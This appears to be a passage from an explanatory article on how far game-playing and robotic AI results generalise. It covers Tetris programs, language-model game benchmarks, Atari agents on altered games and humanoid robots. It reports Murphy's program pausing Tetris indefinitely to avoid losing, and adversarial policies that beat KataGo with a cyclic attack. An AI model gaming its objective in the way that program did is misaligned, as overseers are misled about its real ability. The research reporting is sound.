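| Program | Original rules | Simplified rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dellacherie, weights set by hand | 660,000 | 5.2 million |
| Thiery and Scherrer, weights tuned by computer | 910,000 | 35 million |

Their program was therefore about 1.4 times as good as Dellacherie's in the original game and nearly seven times as good in the simplified one, both far below a factor of 53.

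Commercial versions differ in further ways. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*, a detailed study of the game's code, explains that the version for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a 1980s games console, has two hidden rows above the visible 20. Play ends only when the next piece can't appear. The code also makes the same piece less likely to come twice in a row, whereas researchers usually draw each piece independently.

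The height of the grid greatly affects a program's score. Because good programs can take days to finish a game, many researchers use a grid with 10 rows instead of 20. Gabillon and colleagues published two sets of weights and tested both on each grid. One set averaged about 5,000 lines on the small grid and 29 million on the large one. The other averaged about 4,300 and 51 million. Doubling the height multiplied the scores by thousands and reversed their ranking.

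Some programs are also shown the next piece, as human players are in many versions of the game. They try every placement of the current piece followed by every placement of the next one. A 2005 program that did this cleared 480 million lines, more than nine times the 2013 record. Its higher score doesn't show that it had a better rule, because it had more information than the 2013 program.

Scores also depend heavily on luck. Thiery and Scherrer compare the height of the pile to a random walk. It rises and falls with the pieces that arrive, often dropping almost to nothing, until a run of bad pieces takes it to the top. The standard deviation of these scores is about as large as their average. If a program averages 660,000 lines, about one game in ten will end before 66,000 lines and about one in twenty will pass 2 million, so someone who watches a single game could badly misjudge the program.

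Playing more games makes the average more precise, but only slowly. With 56 games, the true average could easily be a quarter higher or lower than the measured one. Chen and colleagues retested the two sets of weights from 2013 with ten games each on the large grid and got averages of 54 million and 75 million lines, compared with 29 million and 51 million in the original tests. The standard deviations were 54 million and 65 million, so the new results don't contradict the earlier ones, and ten games are too few to show which set is better. On the small grid, where games are short, they played 10,000 games with each set and got averages of 5,152 and 4,189 lines, very close to the original figures.

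### People chose the features

All the high scores in the review come from programs that didn't have to interpret the grid themselves, because people had already decided that holes, wells and transitions mattered and had written the code to count them. The learning programs only had to find six to 21 numbers, or a few more.

Finding good features from the raw grid is harder. When Algorta and Şimşek wrote in 2017, no deep network (a neural network with many layers) had learned to play well from the 200 cells alone. The attempts they cite cleared a couple of hundred lines at most. But people, they note, play reasonably well after a little practice, although nobody had worked out how people decide where to put a piece.

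Reinforcement learning with neural networks has since done better, but mostly with human help of the same kind. Among the leading results that Chen and colleagues list for the small grid, the highest is an average of 4,900 lines, from a program that combined neural networks with the 21 features from 1996. Another program scored 4,800 lines using the newer hand-made features and an easier supply of pieces, which deals all seven shapes in random order before any of them repeats. None of the listed programs learned from raw cells. One of the plain weighted sums from 2013 averaged 5,152 lines when Chen and colleagues ran it again, so the neural networks are roughly level with a simple weighted sum on this grid.

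Chen and colleagues' own program averaged about 3,800 lines after three minutes of training, far less time than earlier methods needed. They call the raw grid impractical as an input and use nine hand-made features. The program rates placements with a single linear layer, which adds up weighted features as Dellacherie's rule does. Their advance is faster simulation and training. Because they supplied the features by hand, the result doesn't show whether a program can learn what matters in Tetris without that help, and few researchers have a reason to try the harder route when six good features are freely available.

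### Murphy's program for Nintendo games

Dellacherie's rule works only for Tetris. The programmer Tom Murphy instead wrote a program to play many NES games without built-in knowledge of any of them. Murphy (2013) presented it in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* at SIGBOVIK, a conference for humorous computer science papers, with a note assuring readers that the work was real.

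The program reads only the console's memory, not the picture or the sound. The memory holds 2,048 bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Games store the score, the level and the player's position in fixed places in this memory. Murphy assumed that winning means some of these numbers go up. He briefly played a game himself, and the program searched the recording for bytes that tended to rise.

A single byte of memory is not enough to measure progress. In *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, the level number falls from 4 to 1 when the player advances from world 1 to world 2. The program therefore looks for ordered lists of bytes and compares them in the way words are alphabetized. It compares the world first, and the level only if the worlds are equal. It finds many such lists from different parts of the recording and gives the most weight to those whose values end much higher than they began.

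The program plays on an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save a game and return to that point later. It keeps 40 sequences of future button presses, built mostly from short pieces of Murphy's own play. Every sixth of a second of game time, it tries the opening of each sequence, follows it with the others and checks how the chosen bytes change. It then returns to the saved moment and plays the opening with the most promising results. It replaces sequences that lead to bad results with new ones. Computing 16 seconds of play takes about an hour.

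Murphy developed the method on *Super Mario Bros.*, and it works well there. The program finished the first level every time, and its latest version finished the second in all of about three attempts. The game treats any contact with an enemy as a stomp if Mario is moving downwards, even when the enemy is above him. The program used this bug to bounce off an enemy and reach a platform. In the third level, Mario jumped into the first easy pit. Murphy thinks this may have been the best option by the program's measure, since Mario lost little progress by restarting nearby and lost lives didn't count.

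Murphy then ran the program on other games with the same settings. In *Bubble Bobble*, it got further than his recording. In *Pac-Man*, it narrowly dodged ghosts but wandered once the remaining dots were too far away for any of its sequences to reach. It did badly at *The Karate Kid*, where the aim is to lower the opponent's health and the program could only look for numbers that go up.

Tetris was one of the program's worst games. The program spent several seconds going in and out of the menu before it started a game. Murphy calls its placements "worse than random", and it did not clear a single line. He suggests that this was because the game gives a few points for placing a piece, wherever it lands, so the program could raise the score by stacking pieces as quickly as possible. In *Super Mario Bros.*, moving right is nearly always progress and shows up in memory at once. Nothing comparable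 in memory rises when a Tetris player keeps the pile tidy. Dellacherie's six features would have supplied information about how tidy the pile was.

When the pile had almost reached the top and the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused and never resumed. Murphy had pressed the start button to begin the game, so that button, which also pauses it, was among the recorded moves the program could use. Any sequence that let the piece fall would have ended the game, while during a pause nothing is lost and some counters probably keep rising. Murphy gives this explanation for the pauses in *Bubble Bobble*, where the byte that tracks the music keeps advancing. The program resumed that game when it found a good sequence, but presumably it never found one in Tetris. A viewer could easily mistake the final pause for a sore loser's trick, or for an understanding that the game was lost.

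Someone who had seen the program play only the Mario levels would probably have overestimated how well it could play Tetris, and someone who had seen only the Tetris game would probably have underestimated how well it could play Mario.

### StackRabbit and human players

StackRabbit, a program by Greg Cannon, plays the same NES version of Tetris far better than any person. It searches possible placements and rates the resulting piles with values it has learned for this game. In a run described in Gizmodo's *Watch an AI Play the Best Game of Tetris You've Ever Seen*, StackRabbit reached level 237 and scored 102,252,920 points in about 65 minutes. The best human scores at the time were a little over 1.6 million.

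These figures are points, and NES Tetris gives far more points for clearing four rows at once than for clearing them separately. StackRabbit therefore keeps a deep well open and waits for an I piece. Dellacherie's rule would penalise that well heavily. Algorta and Şimşek note that a weighted sum of features is probably not the best method under this kind of scoring, because the player has to prepare for a later move. A program that averages millions of lines might therefore score a modest number of points per line.

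The comparison with people also depends on the controls. For this run, Cannon had removed all limits on the program's reaction time and button technique (Nintendo Life, *An AI Broke Tetris on NES and It's Compelling Viewing*, 2022). At level 29 the falling speed doubles, and a person who simply holds down a button can't get a piece to the edge of the grid before it lands. For decades players took this level to be the limit. StackRabbit's huge lead at that time came from fast input as well as good choices, and the score doesn't measure them separately.

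Human players have since shown how much the speed of button presses mattered. Popular Science's *Is Tetris infinite?* recounts how players learned to press faster by vibrating their fingers. In December 2023, 13-year-old Willis Gibson became the first person to play until the game crashed, at level 157. In October 2024, 16-year-old Michael Artiaga passed level 255, after which the counter returns to 0, on a version modified to prevent crashes. He finished with 4,216 lines and 29.4 million points. He got further than StackRabbit and scored about 18 times the human record it had beaten, but less than a third of StackRabbit's points.

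Artiaga's 4,216 lines and the 2013 program's 51 million aren't directly comparable, because he had to place each piece in a fraction of a second for two hours, while the program played without time pressure. Algorta and Şimşek claim that expert players without time pressure would do far better than any existing program, but they give no scores to support this. Nobody could obtain such scores directly, because clearing 51 million lines takes at least 127 million pieces, since each piece has four cells and each row has ten. At one piece a second, a person would have to play for four years without a break.

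### What an observer may conclude

The 2013 program uses a simple method, but it is very reliable at one kind of decision. In an average game, it places well over a hundred million random pieces before it loses. The evidence is also better than for most machine demonstrations, because other researchers reran the program with the same weights and got similar results.

The score shows only how well the program places Tetris pieces one at a time, with no time limit, for one point per row. To judge how far the result applies even to other forms of Tetris, an observer needs to know the rules, the height of the grid, the number of games and whether the program saw the next piece. The score is not evidence that the program could learn another game, because its features have no meaning outside Tetris. Nor does it show that the program could discover what matters in Tetris, because Dellacherie and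 his successors supplied that knowledge.

Human players mostly pick up such knowledge by playing, but a program's makers may have done parts of the task in advance, so it helps to ask which ones. This varies between systems. For example, a language model that gets only a picture of the grid has to find the holes before it can avoid them, unless the software connecting it to the game counts them.

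## Language models at Tetris, and what happens when a game is changed

A language model can attempt Tetris although nobody built it for the game. It gets the rules in words and the board as a picture or a table, and it replies with a move. A high score would therefore be better evidence of general ability than a high score from Dellacherie's rule, which works only for Tetris. In tests from 2025 and 2026, though, language models' scores varied greatly with the software around them.

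### Scores with and without a harness

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested 13 models on six games: Tetris, *Super Mario Bros.*, *Candy Crush*, the number puzzle *2048*, the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban* and the courtroom drama *Ace Attorney*. Without a harness, a model received screenshots and replied with actions. In 40% of these runs, the model failed to beat a player that chose actions at random.

The researchers then added a harness with two modules. The perception module turns the screen into text. For Tetris and the other grid games, it takes the contents of each cell from the game's own data, so the model can't misread the picture. The memory module records recent positions and moves, and adds written lessons about earlier mistakes. With the harness, 86.7% of runs beat random play.

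The Tetris scores, from May 2025, are points rather than lines cleared. Most are averages of three runs, but o1 and o3 played only once because they were expensive.

| Model | Without harness | With harness |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31 | 42 |
| o1 | 13 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 15.0 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.3 | 23.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | no image input | 21.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0 | 16.3 |
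| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.3 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no image input | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 14.7 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.0 | 13.7 |
| o1-mini | no image input | 11.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.7 | 10.3 |
| Random player | 10.2 | |

Eight of the ten models that played from screenshots scored between 11 and 15, only slightly above random play. The harness nearly tripled o1's score, which suggests that o1 could plan placements reasonably well once it was given the positions of the cells. GPT-4o did no better with the same help, so misreading the picture can't have been its only problem. The five highest scores with the harness all came from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

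For *Sokoban* and *2048*, the researchers also tested the modules separately. In *Sokoban*, o4-mini scored 1.3 both on its own and with memory, and 5.3 with perception. In *2048*, GPT-4o scored 70 on its own, below the random player's 100. Perception raised its score only to 73, but memory raised it to 107. Another model, o3, wrote the lessons in the memory module, so a weaker model's score with the harness partly reflects o3's ability.

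Some scores may also have depended on text the model had seen in training. Fans have published transcripts of *Ace Attorney*, and models whose output more closely resembled those transcripts did better at the game. This correlation disappeared when the researchers hid the names, reworded the text and made the models reason explicitly. They considered memorization a negligible problem in Tetris because it has too many possible positions to memorize.

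### Writing a rule instead of choosing moves

In *I Built TetrisBench, Where LLMs Compete at Playing Tetris*, Yoko Li (2026), who works at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes an informal test of models including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. At first, she sent the models the full board as structured text at every turn, together with the current piece and its legal placements. Their moves were inconsistent and often nonsensical, and Gemini 3 Flash had trouble clearing even one line. Because the models received the board as text, misreading an image doesn't explain the result.

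Li then asked the models to write a function for scoring placements, and ordinary code used that function to choose the moves, as Dellacherie's program does with his rule. The models could look at the board during the game and rewrite the function.

The models now played well enough to compete with each other. Li ran hundreds of games between each pair of models, so the win rates only rank the models against each other. Both sides got the same sequence of pieces. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest win rate, 62.0%, and rewrote its function an average of 1.22 times a game. Gemini 3 Flash won 60.3% of its games and averaged 2.68 rewrites a game.

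Li also had models play against people in turns, so that quick reactions gave no advantage. The models beat most of the people, though the significance of this depends on who chose to play. The best players beat some of the models consistently. One of them, a former competitive player called TAFOKINTS, beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 22,300 points to 15,700. Opus had played perfectly for 21 rounds before its opponent caught up.

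TAFOKINTS kept an uneven pile with almost no holes. Li suggests that the strongest players are comfortable in irregular positions, while a model's function works best on the tidy boards it tends to produce. That is plausible, but a single game is weak evidence for it because luck affects Tetris scores so much.

### Which part of the system earned the score

The same kind of model looked hopeless in Li's first version and better than most people in her second. In the second, the model wrote a rule for placing pieces, and ordinary code applied it to every placement, with no fatigue and no errors in tracking the board. The score is evidence that the model can write a useful rule for Tetris, but an observer who saw only this version might wrongly conclude that the model is good at placing the pieces itself. Even its success in writing the rule may depend partly on recall, since descriptions of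 such rules have been public for many years and are probably in the training data.

Researchers can separate the contributions by removing or replacing a component. For instance, they could run Dellacherie's rule through the same code to learn how much a model's scoring function adds. Song and Zhu (2026), in *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility*, made a comparison of this kind with a different Tetris system. Their program used beam search, which explores sequences of moves but keeps only the most promising ones at each step. The number it keeps is the beam width. They measured how many lines the search cleared on its own and how many the system cleared when a language model chose from the search's candidates.

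The experiments used five Qwen models of very different sizes and 40 random sequences of pieces. Each extra unit of beam width added about 1.4 lines when the search worked alone and about 0.5 lines when a model reprocessed its results. Asking the model for more analysis made the results worse, while a prompt that requested only the answer did nearly as well as the search alone. In this system, then, the score came from the search, and the model mostly reduced it. This isn't true of every combination of search and model, since the model's knowledge helped considerably when the task was to rank things, such as countries by population, from unreliable estimates.

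A search can also outperform language models at a game that is new to both. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a preregistered study, tested low-cost models on a new strategy game. The small language models played legal moves but won no more often than a random player would. Against an opponent that followed fixed rules, the best of the paid models won 40.0% of its games, and the others won none. A search that took 60 milliseconds and cost nothing won 95.0% against the same opponent.

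The 40.0% comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. The test also doesn't show how the most capable models of 2026 would have done. But it does clearly show that play can look sensible, with every move legal, and still involve very little skill.

### Changing a familiar game

Researchers can also test a program that has learned a game from experience on a slightly different version of that game. *Breakout*, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, suits this well because researchers can change the layout without changing how the ball moves.

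*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) trained two kinds of program on ordinary *Breakout* and tested them on variants without further training. One used A3C, a form of reinforcement learning that learns which action to take for a given picture. The other was the researchers' own design, a Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball meets a paddle, and then works backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it.

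One variant moved the paddle up by a few pixels, another put a wall in the middle of the screen, and a third replaced the bricks with a group that reappeared somewhere else after each hit. A fourth had no bricks, and the player had to keep three balls in the air. The table gives average scores.

| Program | Paddle moved up | Middle wall | Moving target | Three balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, picture only | 0.6 | 9.6 | 6.8 | −39.4 |
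| A3C, picture and object labels | 11.1 | 8.0 | 6.9 | −17.5 |
| Schema Network | 41.4 | 35.2 | 21.4 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 in the standard game, so its score barely fell when the paddle or the wall moved. But the researchers told it which objects were in the picture, much as Dellacherie supplied the features of a Tetris board. They trained A3C for only 200,000 frames. They also didn't report its score in the standard game, so readers can't tell from the table how far its score fell.

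*Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) reports an A3C program's scores in both the original *Breakout* and variants of it. The program scored over 400 points in the original, which is good by the usual measure, but never more than 3 in the variants. Continuing its training on the variants didn't let it build on what it had learned, and in some cases the earlier training was a handicap.

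A drop in score is easier to interpret if the new version is easier than the old one. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game ran. Most of their changes simplified a game or only affected its appearance. They tested programs that had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, which is about 39 days of play at normal speed. Here are the scores for two of the training methods, PPO and IMPALA:

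| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball turned red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| *Breakout*: all bricks turned red | 391 | 413 | 303 | 247 |
| *Boxing*: player's boxer turned red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
| *Kangaroo*: no enemies or falling coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
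| *Star Gunner*: flying enemies stand still | 29,288 | 4,244 | 166,881 | 878,106 |

In *Pong*, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so a player can tell from the paddle roughly how high the ball is. The trained programs had learned to use this cue, which is why they missed balls that a beginner would have hit when the opponent stopped moving. Nobody could have discovered this from the original score. A standard tool for inspecting such programs, which highlights the parts of the picture that influence a decision, would also have misled its user, because it marks the ball as well as both paddles.

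In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her. She gets points for punching monkeys as well as for reaching the joey. Blüml and colleagues note that the programs put fighting ahead of the rescue. With the monkeys removed, the way to the joey was clear, but PPO scored nothing. Its 13,525 points in the original game had shown that it could collect points, but a viewer would easily have taken them as evidence that it could rescue the joey.

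To check that the new versions really were easier, the researchers recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and a changed version for 15 more. To compare scores across games, Blüml and colleagues used a formula that removes what a random player would get:

change = [(new score − random player's new score) − (old score − random player's old score)] ÷ |old score − random player's old score|

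If a program drops from 200 points to 60 and a random player gets 20 in both versions, the program's lead over random play falls from 180 points to 40, a change of −78%. A change of −100% means the program has become no better than random play.

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in *Bank Heist*, where the new version added police cars, and clearly worse in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the new version had a different maze. Among the programs that learned from pictures, IMPALA held up best, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

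These 15 games aren't a fair sample, because the researchers chose changes that they expected people to handle well and that had already lowered the scores of most programs. Across a wider set of changes in 17 games, IMPALA's average stayed above expert human level. The human players also had a large advantage from experience outside the game, since anyone who has seen a ball knows that a red one bounces the same way. The study shows that a program can reach a superhuman score through shortcuts that fail after a small change, but it can't show how often this happens.

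Programs that received a list of objects instead of a picture coped well with new colours, but most still did much worse when the gameplay changed. Recognising the objects is therefore only part of the difficulty.

### An opponent that searches for a weakness

An opponent can make a game unfamiliar to a program without changing the rules. The best programs for the board game Go have been far stronger than any human for years. Go programs learn mostly by playing against copies of themselves, so they rarely encounter positions that those copies would avoid. An opponent who plays strangely can lead them into such positions.

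*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacking program could find out how KataGo would respond in any position. It learned to let KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then capture the ring. KataGo misjudged the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

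This trick, which the researchers call a cyclic attack, won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that examined about 4,000 positions before each move. It could win even when KataGo examined up to 10 million. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Human players, including novices, can easily learn to defend against it.

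In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to start a small share of the training games from positions typical of the attack. The second was to train an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, so that the defender met many variations of the attack. The third was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the original type was the cause of the weakness.

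The first two defences worked against the attacks that the program had trained on. After the nine rounds, for example, the defender lost only a few per cent of its games to attackers it had already met. The researchers then trained new attackers against the defended programs:

| Defended program | New attacker's win rate | Positions examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, against a new cyclic attack | 65% | 4,096 |
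| KataGo, December 2023, against a different trick | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024, against a larger cyclic attack | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training, against the final attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training, against a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |

In the "different trick", KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't recapture because the rules forbid repeating positions. The vision transformer also lost to cyclic attacks, so the type of network did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program practises against an opponent with the same blind spots.

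KataGo is superhuman when it examines 64 positions per move, so all these defeats happened at settings where it would easily beat any human who played normally. The defences did help, since at high settings the new attackers won much less often than the original one had, and training them took computing power. Still, the attacker that won 81% of its games was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender.

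KataGo's victories over ordinary opponents are good evidence that it will beat other ordinary opponents, but poor evidence of how it will do against someone who studies it for weaknesses. This difference rarely arises with people, because a champion who fell for a trick that novices can avoid would normally spot it after losing to it once or twice.

### Training on one game and succeeding at another task

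The programs tested on altered games, whose results make transfer look almost impossible, had learned only their own game. Language models learn from text on a huge range of subjects before they see a game, and training on a game can improve their performance on other tasks.

*lmgame-Bench* trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on very simple games. One copy practised *Sokoban* with a single box on a six-by-six board. Another practised a form of Tetris on a four-by-four board, with two kinds of block and no rotation. The paper then tested both copies on other tasks. In Blocksworld, the model has to stack blocks in a required order. In WebShop, it searches for and buys products in a simulated online shop. The figures are percentages.

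| Task | Before training | After *Sokoban* | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sokoban*, six by six | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, two kinds of block | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, blocks shown as a list | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, blocks shown as a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

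Training on *Sokoban* more than tripled the success rate on the grid version of Blocksworld, which also requires the model to plan moves in space. It had no effect on mathematics, and the score for database queries fell. The model may have learned something about planning on a grid, but what it learned was tied to how the problem was presented, because the gain disappeared when the researchers described the Blocksworld positions in sentences.

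The improvement in shopping is harder to explain by planning, and some of it probably came from the instructions. In the tests above, the model had to write its thoughts in a fixed format before each action. Without that requirement, the untrained model scored 37.9% on WebShop, about twice the *Sokoban* model's score with it. Two *Sokoban*-trained versions scored 41.8% and 43.8% without it. An advantage of four to six points over 256 test tasks could be partly luck. Game training may mainly have taught the model to act sensibly while following an awkward format.

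### New rules and new games

Another way to test for general ability is to give a model the rules of many games and check whether it can apply them. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, did this with 35 games, including chess, checkers and versions of *Pac-Man* and *Snake*. They wrote the rules and positions as logical statements. For example, one statement might place Pac-Man at column 5, row 3, and a rule would define which facts hold after a move. A conventional program can work out the correct result exactly, so the model's answers can be checked with certainty.

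The strongest of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the correct new position after a single move 95.6% of the time. It listed all the legal moves and no illegal ones 83.9% of the time, and it got the position after five moves exactly right 73.4% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, scored 31.3%, 14.1% and 13.3% on the same three tasks. Even Gemini gave a complete and correct list of moves in only 15% of chess positions, although most of the moves it listed were right.

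Many of these games are well known, so the researchers replaced the names in the rules in case a model was relying on memory. Gemini's rate of exact answers after five moves fell from 73.4% to 64.3% with random strings of characters, and to 58.3% with numbered placeholders such as "term1". Unrelated ordinary words, such as "chair" and "forest", lowered it most, to 52.3%. Familiar names helped, but the model could still follow most games without them, which makes it far more flexible than an Atari program that fails when its paddle changes colour.

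One mistake by Gemini shows how knowledge of the world can interfere with following rules. The written rules of a farming game accidentally let players keep goods that, by common sense, they should have given up. Gemini identified the missing rules when asked directly, but while simulating the game it applied them as if they were there, as a person might.

Świechowski and colleagues tested whether models could follow rules, which is necessary but not sufficient for playing well. To test how well models play, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had OpenAI's o1 invent and code 1,000 two-player games. They discarded games that didn't work, ran too long or had no clearly better strategy to find, which left 126. In one, players take turns claiming squares on a line, never next to a claimed square, until one of them can't move.

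The opponents were programs that had learned each game by reinforcement learning and also searched ahead. Each language model played 30 games against every opponent and was given the rules and a list of legal moves. GPT-4o won 8.9% of its games and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 9.5%. Three reasoning models did much better, with o3-mini winning 31.1%, DeepSeek-R1 32.5% and o1 36.3%. Most defeats came from weak play, and only a small share came from illegal moves.

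For each game, Verma and colleagues deliberately chose an opponent that another trained program could beat, and those stronger programs won 91% of the time. But the stronger programs had trained on the game for a million steps, while the language models had only read its rules. A language model that still wins a third of its games has some ability to play unfamiliar games. The reasoning models were about four times as successful as the others.

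These results date from May 2025, and the general game playing results come from models released by 2025, so both are more likely to understate than overstate what models could do by October 2026. Both tests also give the player the rules, whereas ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark, uses unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out.

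## Why robots dance well and handle objects badly

Robots' abilities are as uneven as those of game-playing programs. In about ten years, robots have gone from falling over in doorways to outrunning the fastest people, but they still can't reliably handle ordinary objects.

### From the 2015 falls to the 2026 Games

In June 2015, about two dozen robots competed in the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a simulated disaster response run by the US Defense Department's research agency. The tasks included getting out of a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Human operators directed the robots over a deliberately unreliable connection. Many robots fell, some while trying to open the door. The winner, from the Korean institute KAIST, took nearly 45 minutes to finish eight tasks.

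More recent progress has been fast. At the 2025 Spring Festival Gala, a televised Chinese New Year show, robots walked stiffly across the stage waving handkerchiefs. In February 2026, according to Understanding AI, Unitree's robots performed a martial arts routine alongside people, with spins, jumps and backflips. The winning robot in Beijing's 2025 half marathon took two hours and 40 minutes. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a robot called Lightning finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. Only 38% of that year's entries ran autonomously, and people steered the rest by remote control.

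The robot record for 100 metres fell three times at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. Tiangong Ultra robots ran 9.39 seconds on 22 August and 8.86 on 25 August, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), and the record fell to 8.64 in the final on 26 August. All three times beat Usain Bolt's human record. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the 8.86 a significant milestone because balance, control and the force of each footfall become harder to manage as speed increases. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that track events required full autonomy "except for the 100-meter and 400-meter hurdles", so it is unclear whether the sprinters had to run without human help.

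The same Games included 21 contests set in places such as hotels, homes and factories, which were much harder for robots. In the firefighting contest, each robot had 30 minutes to identify hazardous substances, shut off three valves and put out a fire with an extinguisher. Three of the 12 teams that competed on 16 August finished, according to Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026). The Tiangong team completed one of the three tasks. It comes from the Beijing centre that built the winning sprinter, according to Zhang and Chen's *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (2026). Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that robots also struggled to hammer nails.

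A rescue with several stages gives a robot more chances to fail than a nine-second sprint, so these results aren't a fair comparison of running and handling. The conditions differed too. One team blamed rain and changing light, which affect how well a robot recognises and grasps things. In the household contest, robots tidied a living room, folded clothes and hung up washing. Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026) reports that the judges halved the weight of any run in which a person intervened.

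### Practising in simulation

An engineer who wants a robot to run can describe nearly everything that matters in advance, including the weight and length of each part, the strength of the motors and the shape of the floor. A physics simulator uses these facts to calculate how the body will move when the motors push. At first the simulated robot falls over. Reinforcement learning rewards it for staying upright and moving forward, and over many attempts it learns to run. Falls in a simulator break nothing, and a computer can run thousands of copies at once, so the robot can get years of practice in a few days.

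To train a robot to dance, engineers add a recording of human movement. The program earns more reward the more closely the robot's joints follow the recording while the robot keeps its balance. Zhang and Chen report that the Beijing centre used human motion data to train its robots for an obstacle race. Engineers also vary the simulated weights and the grip of the floor during training, so that the program still works when the real robot differs slightly from the simulated one.

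Alan Fern of Oregon State University, who helped build the two-legged robot Cassie, told Scientific American that robots like Lightning were probably also trained in simulation. He credited the improvement since 2025 to engineering and investment and saw no scientific advance in the walking itself. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, noted that the fastest robots have huge hip and knee motors and small arms mainly for balance. Such a body would be poorly suited to housework even with much better software.

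Brian Machado, the head of the start-up Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". But a pillow gives way under the fingers, a bag of crisps crumples and a glass of water spills if it tilts. To practise with these objects in simulation, a robot needs a realistic model of each one, including how it bends and how slippery it is. Small errors in these models matter because a grasp can depend on a few millimetres or a slight change in pressure. Household tasks also vary more than running does. A running robot repeatedly touches one floor with two feet, while a household robot handles different objects in a different arrangement each time.

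Some manipulation skills transfer from simulation to real robots, especially with rigid objects. But engineers can't list everything in a kitchen in advance the way they can list a robot's parts.

### Picking up a can

Picking up a drinks can, Karol Hausman's example of a task that is surprisingly hard for robots, involves at least four problems.

The robot first has to find the can, which means picking out its outline among other objects and judging how far away it is. Many robots measure distance with sensors that send out light and detect the reflection. Shiny metal can scatter the light in misleading directions, and clear glass or plastic lets most of it through. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) describes finding an object in a crowded scene and working out where to grasp it as unsolved problems.

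Next, the robot has to plan a grasp. A standard can is about 6.6 cm wide. If the gripper opens to 10 cm, it has 1.7 cm to spare on each side, so an error of 2 cm may knock the can over. The robot also has to find joint positions that bring its hand to the can without its elbow hitting a bottle. The best grasp also depends on the next step, since the robot can't pour with its hand over the top of the can.

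The third problem is how hard to squeeze. Two fingers hold up a can by friction. If each finger presses with force N and the coefficient of friction is μ, each can support a weight of up to μN. To hold a can of mass m, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, the robot needs

2μN ≥ mg, or N ≥ mg ÷ 2μ

These are the smallest forces that would work for three cans, using round figures for illustration:

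| Can | Mass | Friction (μ) | Force needed from each finger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and dry | 350 g | 0.5 | 3.4 newtons |
| Full and wet | 350 g | 0.2 | 8.6 newtons |
| Empty and dry | 15 g | 0.5 | 0.15 newtons |

The full dry can and the empty one may look the same on camera. Holding the full wet can takes nearly 60 times as much force as holding the empty one, and that much force may dent the empty can. Lifting a can quickly takes even more force, because the fingers have to accelerate it as well as support it.

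People solve this problem largely by touch. According to Newman, a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot's fingertip, but none has made them durable enough for heavy use. Newman adds that some robot hands have at least as many joints as a human one, but none matches the human hand's combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability.

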